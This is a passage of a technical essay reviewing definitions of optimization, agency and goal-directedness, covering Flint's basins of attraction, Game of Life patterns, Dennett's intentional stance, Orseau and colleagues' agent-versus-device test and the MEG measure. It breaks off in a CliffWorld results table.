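Flint writes that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever", and takes the starting set to be every number the computer can represent. The target is the single value √2. The update rule does not support this claim. One can rewrite the rule as

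new x = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

When x² is above 252 (|x| above about 15.87), the factor in brackets is negative and the estimate changes sign. When x² is above 502 (|x| above about 22.4), the factor is below −1, so the estimate also grows in magnitude at every step.

| Starting estimate | After one step | Result (own working) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | Stops at once and returns 0 |
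| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | Changes sign again and ends at √2 |
| 23 | −25.48 | Grows until the program crashes |

A start at zero fails because the slope is zero there, at the top of a hump between the objective's two lowest points. A start at one billionth also fails because the slope there is small enough to trigger the stopping rule.

With Flint's stated inputs, the verdict is no. It becomes yes if the basin contains only numbers from 0.001 to 15, or if the target set includes both roots and the basin contains all numbers with absolute value from 0.001 to 15. The program is the same in all three cases, so a verdict means little without the basin and target set used to reach it.

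The limits of the basin also depend on details unrelated to the goal. A step size ten times smaller would move the outer limit from 22.4 to about 70.7 (own working). Choosing an objective without a hump would not remove the limit. The function x⁴ is convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a single bowl, but with a step size of 0.001 gradient descent on it also fails from any start beyond about 22.4 (own working). Flint's claim elsewhere that gradient descent on a convex function is certain to reach the lowest point given enough time is therefore not true in general when the step size is fixed.

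The target also needs some width. Flint says that the disturbed and undisturbed runs give answers identical to the last bit if they have time to converge fully. With the stopping rule in the code, their answers differ in the ninth decimal place, because a run that starts at 1 approaches the root from below and a run overwritten with 5 approaches it from above (own working). When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are less stable than the essay had claimed. A target set that includes every number within a billionth of √2 allows for such differences.

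The idea behind the example still holds after these corrections, since the program recovers from a wide range of disturbances. But the corrections show how easy it is to overestimate the size of a basin, even when the whole system is a few lines of code.

### How much smaller the target must be

The essay gives several definitions that are not equivalent, as one reader pointed out. Some require a "small" target set and a "broad" basin, while another requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The difference matters for the universe as a whole, which tends toward maximum disorder. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already highly disordered, so Flint says that it isn't an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one. It would qualify under the definition that requires only a larger basin.

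If the target set contains all but one of the possible states, a defender of the definition could say that the system optimizes very weakly. Flint replied similarly about a rock in a box, where every state is a target. The degree of optimization could depend on the size of the target set relative to the basin, in which case the rock would score zero.

However, the ratio depends on how one describes the system. One reader imagined adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero. Each one enlarges the basin but leaves the target set the same size. For example, a program that resets one 64-bit variable takes 2⁶⁴ states to one, and adding a second, useless 64-bit variable raises this to 2¹²⁸ states to one (own working). The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but expected the result still to depend on prior assumptions.

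A related objection concerns programs that don't improve an estimate step by step, such as one that solves for the lowest point algebraically and writes down the answer. Someone defended Flint's definition by saying that the memory could have held anything beforehand and always ends up holding the solution, so this program also converges from a large set of states to a small one. But the same is true of any deterministic program with a fixed output. A line of code that keeps writing 1.41421356 into memory would then be a more robust optimizing system than gradient descent, because it recovers even when the memory is set to 23 (own working). The critic replied that a program that solves an optimization problem seems to be an optimizer in a much stronger sense than an arbitrary program, a difference that robust convergence alone does not capture.

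One could measure the size of the target set by its probability. However, a discussion of *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) points out that if the system is optimizing for the target, the target should be likely, and therefore not small. Using two probabilities seems to resolve this, one for where the state might have been and another for where the system takes it. That would bring back something very like Yudkowsky's default distribution, which Flint's definition had seemed to avoid.

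Other readers wanted to replace the target set with an ordering or a utility function. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because they would always like to go faster. Flint recognised the problem, and the essay includes a similar case of a person who wants money and has no upper limit in mind. But he worried that every system moves up *some* ordering, and that an ordering makes it harder to say what it would mean for a system to get back on track. He thought an ordering might work if the definition also included a measure of how tightly the system constrains its own future.

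### Attractors and the perturbation clause

A dynamical system is a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. Mathematicians call a set of states an attractor if the system approaches it from many starting points and stays near it after small disturbances. An attractor may be a single point, like the bottom of a bowl, or a repeating cycle, like the swing of a pendulum clock.

Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to this one. Vanessa Kosoy, whose review of the essay won a prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*, argues that the two are the same and that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, the system will still reach it after any disturbance that leaves the system in the basin. Flint had also wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions but not others, as a ball in a valley does.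 Kosoy answers that this is completely standard.

The square root program supports Kosoy's point about single disturbances. Each step depends only on the current estimate, so overwriting the estimate with 5 has the same effect as starting the program at 5. But repeated disturbances can keep the program from reaching its target. If someone resets the estimate to 1 every hundred steps, it stays inside the basin but never gets beyond about 1.29 (own working). The clause is therefore redundant if it means one disturbance, or a few followed by enough time to recover. If it means disturbances that never stop, it adds a requirement, and the analyst has to say how often they occur.

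Calling the concept an attractor makes it less novel and shows how broad it is, but doesn't refute it. *Defining optimization* notes that very simple systems have attractors, although most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. It still counts attractors as optimizers, and considers agents the more interesting kind.

### The Game of Life

The choice of inputs is easier to see in a system simple enough to specify completely. In October 2021, Vika and Ramana Kumar restated Flint's ideas for Conway's Game of Life in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rules don't distinguish between an agent and its environment,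 since both are arrangements of cells.

The post calls any such arrangement a *pattern*. A *context* is the pattern that surrounds the one under study, and a *property* is a set of board states. The definition of robustness is then:

Pattern p is robust for property P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the board made by placing p in that context eventually reaches a state in P.

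The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. A disturbance is part of the starting board, such as a group of cells that travels across the grid and later hits the pattern. The post compares four patterns with Flint's physical examples.

| Pattern | What it does | Physical counterpart | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A square of four live cells that stays as it is | Bottle cap | No |
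| Glider | Moves diagonally across the grid | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Absorbs certain gliders and returns to its own shape | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Moves around looking for patterns to absorb | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

For the eater, P is a board that is empty apart from the eater, and C contains boards with gliders coming toward it. C had to be narrowed after a commenter pointed out that an eater can absorb only gliders, not moving patterns in general, and only if they arrive along a particular diagonal.

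They also had to drop one of their original cases, the empty board, which they had counted as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells on it soon die out. They realised that stray cells placed far enough from any finite pattern also die and leave the pattern unchanged, so every finite pattern would qualify. A commenter accepted that result and proposed treating the distant cells and the pattern as two independent optimizing systems. The authors preferred a definition that excluded such uninteresting cases.

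Whether the block meets Flint's definition also depends on which disturbances count. If any one of its four cells is deleted, the block restores itself in a single step, because the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours. Adding a live cell next to the block can destroy it. If single-cell deletions are the only disturbances, the intact block and the four versions missing one cell all lead to the intact block, so it meets the definition (own working). The published "no" makes sense for a wider range of disturbances, such as collisions with gliders.

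The post also defines a pattern as retargetable for a set of goals if a small change can make it robust for any one of them within the same set of contexts. Rotating a *glider gun*, which produces a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the grid. The rotation is simple to describe, though it alters many cells. Changing the input on the tape of a pattern that works as a general computer can make it produce different outputs, and that change is small by every measure the post discusses. The post does not settle on one measure, either for changes or for target sets, so it still leaves open how small a target must be.

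They suspected that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, something in its surroundings may make that change by accident. For example, a small change to the computer's input can redirect its output or disrupt it. The conflict need not be strict, since a barrier could protect the input from accidents while still letting the user change it.

Robustness is hard to achieve in the Game of Life. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many self-maintaining patterns in various ways and found that resilience was rare. A commenter on the 2021 post sketched a pattern that could absorb any single glider, using a wall that collapses predictably and machinery that rebuilds it. The repair would be so slow that two gliders arriving a million steps apart could still destroy the pattern. The same commenter said it was an open problem whether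 any pattern can recover from a change to any one of its cells. *Conway's game Life perturbed* (2025) proposes a version of the game in which single cells very rarely flip at random, and presents the question of whether immortal patterns exist as its main challenge.

### Learning across unknown environments

Kosoy's main objection is that Flint's definition leaves out learning, which is essential to agents. An agent can steer any of a class of worlds toward an outcome, not just one particular world, and it has to learn because it doesn't know in advance which world it is in. Kosoy summarises agency as optimization plus learning.

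Whether a definition of optimization requires learning affects what "AI risk" covers. Kosoy argues that without this requirement, a category of "optimization risks" would include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because the climate would be optimizing for higher temperatures. These dangers need very different solutions from AI. Flint partly conceded the point in an earlier exchange, when he accepted that a galaxy collapsing into a black hole is an optimizing system and said that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

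The objection is strong against using Flint's definition to detect agents, but weaker against the definition itself, because Flint explicitly treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems. Kosoy replies that the essay doesn't explain what distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems, and that its example of an optimizing system without an agent, a tree, tells us little about AI.

One could try to add the missing part within Flint's framework. A commenter on the essay proposed defining a task as an environment together with a target set. Under this proposal, an object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target, and its intelligence is more general if it can solve more tasks of more varied kinds. Flint liked this and added that the object should succeed in a reasonably broad range of environments for each task.

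The set C in the Game of Life definition already covers that range, since the same pattern has to succeed in every context in C without advance information about which one it will meet. An eater does this without learning anything, because its contexts are so similar that one fixed response works for all of them. In a more varied set, a fixed response would presumably fail, and the pattern would have to detect which context it was in and respond accordingly. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves open whether there is a class of contexts in which a pattern must do something like perceive its surroundings to be robust.

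## Agency as usefulness of the intentional stance

Robust convergence concerns where a system goes. Another approach starts from how an observer can best predict it.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but would take far too long. From the *design stance*, the player would assume that every part works as designed and trace the program's instructions. The best chess computers of the time were too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. The player can instead take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and goals, working out the most rational move given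 these, and expecting the computer to make it.

A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and only the physical stance can predict the breakdown. A prediction from the intentional stance fails in that case too, and also if every part works but the design is poor. However, it requires the player to know much less about the machine.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the method in more detail:

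1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. A first rule is to include every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

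The intentional stance often fails to single out one action, but it still narrows the possibilities. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable.

An *intentional system* is one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Dennett claims that there is nothing more to being a believer than being such a system. The stance works for people nearly all the time, for most other mammals most of the time, and to some extent even for clams, which keep their shells shut while they "believe" there is danger.

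### The lectern

The definition seems to count everything as an agent. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We can attribute to it the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He answers that the stance adds no predictive power in this case. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit that. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

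This answer has the awkward consequence that whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's circuit can predict its behavior without attributing beliefs to it, and a sufficiently clever physicist could do the same with people. In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later, he wanted to discourage the conclusion that whether something has beliefs is up to the observer. He said that adopting the stance is a free choice, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

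To defend this, Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers as he dials. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Even if the Martians predict every movement correctly, they have missed a real pattern if they don't see this.

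The two answers are hard to reconcile. The lectern doesn't count as an agent because we could predict it without the intentional stance, yet people still count as agents when the Martians can predict them without it. The difference has to be that people's behaviour, unlike the lectern's, contains a pattern that the physical description misses.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes "pattern" more precise with a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots printed wrongly. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes fewer bits if there are few errors. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

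This no longer depends on how clever the observer is, but it doesn't exclude the lectern, because "it wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of 900 identical positions. Excluding the lectern requires comparing this description with the best description that mentions no desires, such as "it doesn't move".

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. These behaviours probably share no physiological feature that distinguishes them from the animal's other behaviour. Describing them all as attempts to get food unifies them. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so there is much less to unify.

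### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison that the lectern example requires, between describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent. A device description gives the probabilities of the system's next output directly from its inputs and outputs so far. An agent description derives those probabilities by working out which outputs would best serve the agent's goal in a given model of the environment.

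There are many devices and many agents, so each class makes its predictions as a weighted average over its members. Let M_d be the probability that the device average gives to the observed outputs, and M_g the probability that the agent average gives to them. If both classes start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The prior weights within each class matter too. One theoretically attractive choice, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives a device a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits as a computer program. With enough data, the resulting average can predict any behaviour that a program can produce. But a program can contain a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device that is longer by a fixed amount, the length of the planner. This puts an upper limit on the probability of agency. A planner of only 10 bits would put the limit at 0.999 (own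 working). A real planner would be far longer, so the limit would be closer to 1.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises devices for computing time. This creates the opposite problem. Agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. A different penalty could reverse a close verdict.

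### The grid-world experiments

The experiments use a much simpler setting, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path, and the test calculates whether the path looks more like the work of a device or an agent.

A device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible moves, there are 24 contexts. The device average starts with no opinion about any of them and learns from counts. If a context has come up n times, the probability of a given move is the number of times the triangle made that move there, plus one, divided by n + 4. Six identical moves in the same context therefore have a probability of

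1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84

whereas random guessing would give 1/4096 (own working).

An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. For every square and goal, the test works out which moves are best. The model allows for mistakes, so the agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The test averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

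If each step has only one best move, a path of 19 best moves has probability 1/20 under that goal, and a path of 19 moves with one mistake has probability 1/1140 (own working). Because ε can be as high as 1, the agent class also includes systems that reliably avoid the best move, even though they don't seem to be pursuing the goal in any ordinary sense.

In the table, each score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a class assigns to the whole path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability.

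| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds (own working) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Toward magenta, then to green, one goal throughout | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 1 trillion to 1 |
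| The same path, with goal changes allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

(For the path along the walls, the final probability that Orseau and colleagues report implies odds of about 31 million to 1 instead, which doesn't match their two scores. The verdict is the same either way.)

The test's verdicts agree with common sense, but some need careful interpretation. The triangle's indirect route takes 66 steps when 36 would do, yet the test gives the observer more confidence that the triangle is an agent on that route than on the direct one. This can happen because a longer path supplies more evidence, even if the triangle is less competent.

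In the experiment, the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall path better than wanting a balloon does. Orseau and colleagues think that saying the triangle wants to avoid walls also loses its appeal once one notices this rule. That may be so, but the experiment doesn't test it, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

The verdict on the path with a change of goal depends on whether the model allows such changes. If the agent has to keep the same goal throughout, its route looks terrible and the test returns "device" with near certainty. If the agent can change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so that changes become rarer over time, the test returns "agent" for the same path, also with near certainty. Allowing changes is reasonable because people do change their minds halfway, but the observer has to think of including that possibility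 in the model.

Neither class explains the random path well. Treating each of the 100 moves as a random choice among four equally likely options would score 138.6, better than both (own working). The test has no third option, so it gives a 92% probability that the path came from a device. MEG compares a goal with chance rather than with a rival class.

### Compression and accident

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach, which they describe as counting something as an agent if a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. One is that if a system makes only a single choice between two options, the description is already very short, and no goal can shorten it.

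For example, suppose a system can press one of two buttons, and the observer considers only one goal, which favours the left button. If the system presses the left button n times, the formulas for both classes give this record a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the probability of agency stays at one half however long the observer watches (own working).

The result changes when the system faces different situations. Suppose a lamp shows one of ten colours, the correct button depends on the colour, and the system presses the correct button twice for each colour. The device class has to learn ten separate habits and gives this record a probability of 1/59,049. The agent class needs only one goal and gives it 1/21, so the odds favour an agent by about 2,800 to 1 (own working). This resembles Bennett's condition, since one goal unites ten otherwise unrelated habits.

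However, the agent class is given the list of correct buttons as part of the model of the environment, with no complexity penalty. A penalty of one bit per colour would reduce the odds to less than 3 to 1 (own working). Omitting the penalty is fair if the observer knew beforehand what each button does. If the observer invented the list to fit the presses, the agent description has the same problem as in the lectern example.

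So the first objection is right about very small problems but weakens as the number of situations grows. One could also defend a probability of one half as the proper response to a single choice, which is hardly any evidence. But the test still can't determine whether simple systems are agents. Kenton and colleagues want a test that can, because even a system with one binary choice may adapt when its circumstances change.

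Their second objection, which the rock in the pipe illustrates, is that the test may count a mapping as an agent when it is optimal only by accident. The answer to the lectern example helps here, since "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as briefly as any goal does. A complicated mapping that happened to suit some goal in every situation observed so far would be a harder case, because the test would call it an agent. Orseau and colleagues might accept that result, since they are willing to describe AlphaGo's policy network by its goal even though it only reacts.

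Such an accident becomes less likely as the observations cover more kinds of situations. If the observer saw someone widen the pipe, the rock's failure to respond would be evidence against its having the goal of blocking water. The objection is therefore strongest when all the observations come from similar circumstances and nobody has interfered.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking the intentional stance* makes a similar point about AI. Even if the stance has predicted a system well so far, none of the observed circumstances involved human extinction, so the commenter questions why we should trust the stance when it predicts extinction. The commenter accepts it as an account of the human concept of agency, but wants something more for arguments about AI risk, such as details of the mechanism or an analysis of the system's inductive biases (roughly, which patterns it tends to learn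 from its data).

Dennett had noticed that systems differ in how they respond to new surroundings. If a thermostat's control mechanism is connected to a water tank, it will regulate the water without changing internally. A system with richer senses would detect its new surroundings and change its internal state to suit them. Dennett treats this as a difference of degree between simple and complex intentional systems, whereas Kenton and colleagues make adaptation the test of agency.

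### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs, rather than comparing two kinds of prediction. They assume that the observer already knows exactly how the machine works. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly, receives clues about it, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on the actions it takes.

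An interpretation assigns to each internal state of the machine a set of probabilities for the hidden states of such a problem. It must meet two conditions. When the machine receives an input and moves to a new state, the new state's probabilities must be those Bayes' rule gives after that input. The machine's outputs must also be optimal for the problem, given those probabilities. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the problem together an agent.

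A counter can illustrate this (own working). It starts at zero, goes up by one on a plus signal and down by one on a minus signal, and points right if the count is above zero and left otherwise. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and each signal is correct four times in five, with plus meaning "right" and minus meaning "left". Let a count of n represent odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the prize is on the right. By Bayes' rule, each plus signal should multiply the odds by 4, which is what adding one to the count does. If the reward is for pointing at the prize, pointing at the more likely box is optimal, so the interpretation passes.

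Other interpretations also pass. If the signals are correct nine times in ten, a count of n stands for odds of 9ⁿ to 1. The plus signal could also mean "left", with a reward for pointing at the empty box, which would give the counter the opposite beliefs and goal without changing its behavior.

These interpretations don't require a real prize. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the check doesn't involve the machine's real surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences an imagined world. But the check is very strict about updating, which must follow Bayes' rule exactly. If the counter can't go above 5, both readings of the signals fail there, because another plus should change the odds but doesn't change the count (own working).

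McGregor and colleagues ignore a system's internal states and consider only how it would behave under every possible sequence of inputs. An interpretation in their framework is an imagined environment that also issues a success signal, which the system cannot see. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success.

This can lead to odd beliefs. Suppose that on its first step a system either succeeds and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, and can't tell which room it is in. In X it needs action A to succeed again, and in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. Even if X is 90% likely, it should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and a second success is worth nothing. The system therefore behaves as though it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always update the attributed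 beliefs in this way, by applying Bayes' rule and assuming that success has not yet occurred. They also show that the same behaviour has a permissible interpretation with ordinary Bayesian updating. These results hold for systems with unlimited memory, but not for every system with limited memory.

Orseau and colleagues' method returns a probability, while these frameworks return a set of permissible interpretations, which is usually large. It is also hard for a system to have no such interpretation. For any deterministic behaviour, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything else, so that behaviour is the only optimal one. Random behaviour can never be the only optimal one, because it mixes several deterministic behaviours that would each do as well. A system's behaviour can therefore be the only optimal one for some goal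 if and only if it is deterministic, and this criterion does not match what people mean by an agent.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They point out that such a test assumes well-defined classes of both. They describe their argument as a kind of no-go theorem and a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues.

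The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal without a penalty, but it is a weaker objection to a test with priors. A description of the goal of doing exactly what one does must include the whole behaviour. It is therefore about as long as a description of the device, and a prior that favours short descriptions gives the agent no advantage. In the grid world, that goal isn't on the list of possible goals. The test can still separate agents from devices, but only relative to the goals and weights that the observer chose.

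Without such weights, it is again permissible to interpret the lectern as an agent, because it always stays put and there is an environment in which staying put is its only route to success. McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power, may supply the missing part, but they say they have only begun to work on it.

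## Goal-directedness as predictability under maximum entropy

MEG measures how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. Unlike the test by Orseau and colleagues, it compares the goal with random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues adapted MEG from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal that best explains a system's behaviour.

### Building the measure

1. Choose the decision variables (the system's choices), the target variables (the outcomes it might care about) and a utility function over the targets.
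2. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could attain.
3. For each level, take the most random policy that attains exactly that level.
4. From these, pick the policy that best predicts the observed one.
5. Subtract the score that uniform guessing would get.

Step 3 follows Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution consistent with one's assumptions. The only assumption here is that the system achieves a certain level of success at the goal. Because step 2 includes every level of success, a system can be goal-directed without being very good at reaching its goal.

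In symbols:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

The sum is over the decisions D, s is what the system observes before each decision, and |D| is the number of options at that decision. E_π is the average when the system follows its actual policy π, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 3. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

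For a single decision, the policies from step 3 all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The sum is over all options d′. The *rationality parameter* β sets the level of competence. When β is zero, every option is equally likely. A large positive β puts nearly all the probability on the best option, and a large negative β puts it on the worst.

Suppose a system can press one of three buttons, worth 0, 3 and 4, and presses them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Its expected utility is 3.4. The most random policy with that expected utility has a β of about 0.55 and presses the buttons 6.5%, 34.1% and 59.4% of the time. The average log probability of the observed presses is −0.85 under this policy and −1.10 under uniform guessing, so MEG is about 0.25 (own working).

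| Policy | Expected utility | MEG (own working) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best button | 4 | 1.10 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| Always the middle button | 3 | 0.09 |
| Best three times in four, otherwise worst | 3 | 0.09 |
| Uniformly random | 2.33 | 0 |
| Always the worst button | 0 | 1.10 |

The two policies with an expected utility of 3 get the same score, although they have little else in common. The same holds for any two policies with equal expected utility, because the policy that predicts best always has the same expected utility as the observed policy, and the score depends on nothing else about the observed policy (own working). For a fixed goal and environment, MEG therefore ranks all better-than-random policies in order of expected utility. It adds a scale that shows how far a policy must depart from random choice to reach a given expected utility.

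For a single decision, MEG is the same kind of quantity as Garrabrant's smallest divergence, with uniform random choice as the default and the two distributions swapped (own working). Because of the swap, a system that never fails gets a finite score.

### Many decisions in a row

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem with a series of steps. At each step, the system observes the current state and chooses an action. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some randomness. Each state has a utility, and the total utility is the sum over all steps.

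The formula for π_β still works if one replaces the utility of an option with its *soft Q-value*, which also takes later steps into account. At the last step n, this is just the expected utility. At earlier steps it is

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

where s′ is the next state and the sum is over the actions a′ available there. The logarithm is a softened maximum. With a very large β it picks out the value of the best next action, and with a smaller β it also gives credit for having several good ones.

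To compute MEG for a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues use this algorithm:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the soft Q-values, and from them the policy π_β.
3. Subtract the expected utility of π_β from that of the observed policy.
4. Raise β if the difference is positive and lower it if it is negative.
5. Repeat until the two expected utilities match, then calculate the score.

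The difference in step 3 is the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β. Accuracy has no local maxima below its global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal β. For an optimal policy, the best β may be infinite, in which case the algorithm only approaches the correct score.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they report the highest score of any utility function in a class. The class can contain every utility function over a chosen set of target variables.

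The choice of utility class can change a score drastically. Always pressing the middle button scores 0.09 when the buttons are worth 0, 3 and 4, but 1.10 if the class includes a utility function that ranks the middle button first. If the class includes every utility function over the three buttons, each policy has some β and utility function that reproduce it exactly. With a class this rich, MEG measures how far a policy is from uniformly random, and the 10%, 20%, 70% policy scores 0.30 (own working).

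For MDPs, the algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. Roughly, it raises the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than π_β does. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

### Four proved properties

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged, because the most random policy for each level of success stays the same. Methods that fix β at 1 lack this property. For the three buttons, such a method gives the best one a probability of 72%, which rises to 88% if all the utilities are doubled (own working).

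The multiplier can be negative, which reverses the goal, so always pressing the worst button scores as high as always pressing the best. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident, and that consistently terrible performance is also unlikely to be accidental. For anyone who would rather call such a system negatively goal-directed, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

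MEG is never below zero, because uniform guessing is always a candidate policy and scores zero. It is never above the sum of log |D| over all decisions, because a policy can at best predict every decision with certainty. A single two-way choice can score at most 0.69, which a mouse reaches by always going toward the cheese. A system reaches the upper bound if its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one. Longer tasks have higher maximums because they provide more evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

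A score of zero doesn't imply random behaviour. A system that presses the middle button seven times in nine and the worst button otherwise has the same expected utility as guessing, so it scores zero for this utility function (own working).

A system scores zero for any goal it cannot causally influence, because all its policies then have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform policy.

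Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether the measure handles such cases properly. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese and argue that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so any agent would count as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. In another case, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and they think the result may depend on how one formalises "affecting" the utility.

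MEG is zero in both cases, however one draws the causal model, because the proof assumes only that every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only in the sense that they all score zero. The objection would work against a definition that counted any optimal policy as goal-directed. MEG does not do this, because it subtracts the score for guessing.

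Suppose a system can influence a target only through some intermediate variables, and knowing these makes its decisions irrelevant to predicting the target. If the class of utility functions includes every function of the variables in question, the system's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. MacDermott and colleagues prove this by giving each intermediate state the average utility of the target values that follow from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under the new function as under the old one, so any prediction of the system's decisions based on a utility function over the target can also be made with one over the intermediate variables.

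If an agent has a goal for next week and affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must therefore appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's state as about next week's, so an observer can get evidence of its goal-directedness without waiting a week.

The condition can fail when the right intermediate state depends on circumstances. For example, suppose a courier takes each parcel to the address on its label. Her final location alone doesn't determine whether the delivery was correct, because that also depends on the label, which influenced her route. She may look very goal-directed about correct deliveries without being goal-directed about any particular place. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the target variables when a system follows instructions.

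### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. A goal square gives +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network to assign utilities to states.

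One experiment measured optimal policies while the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
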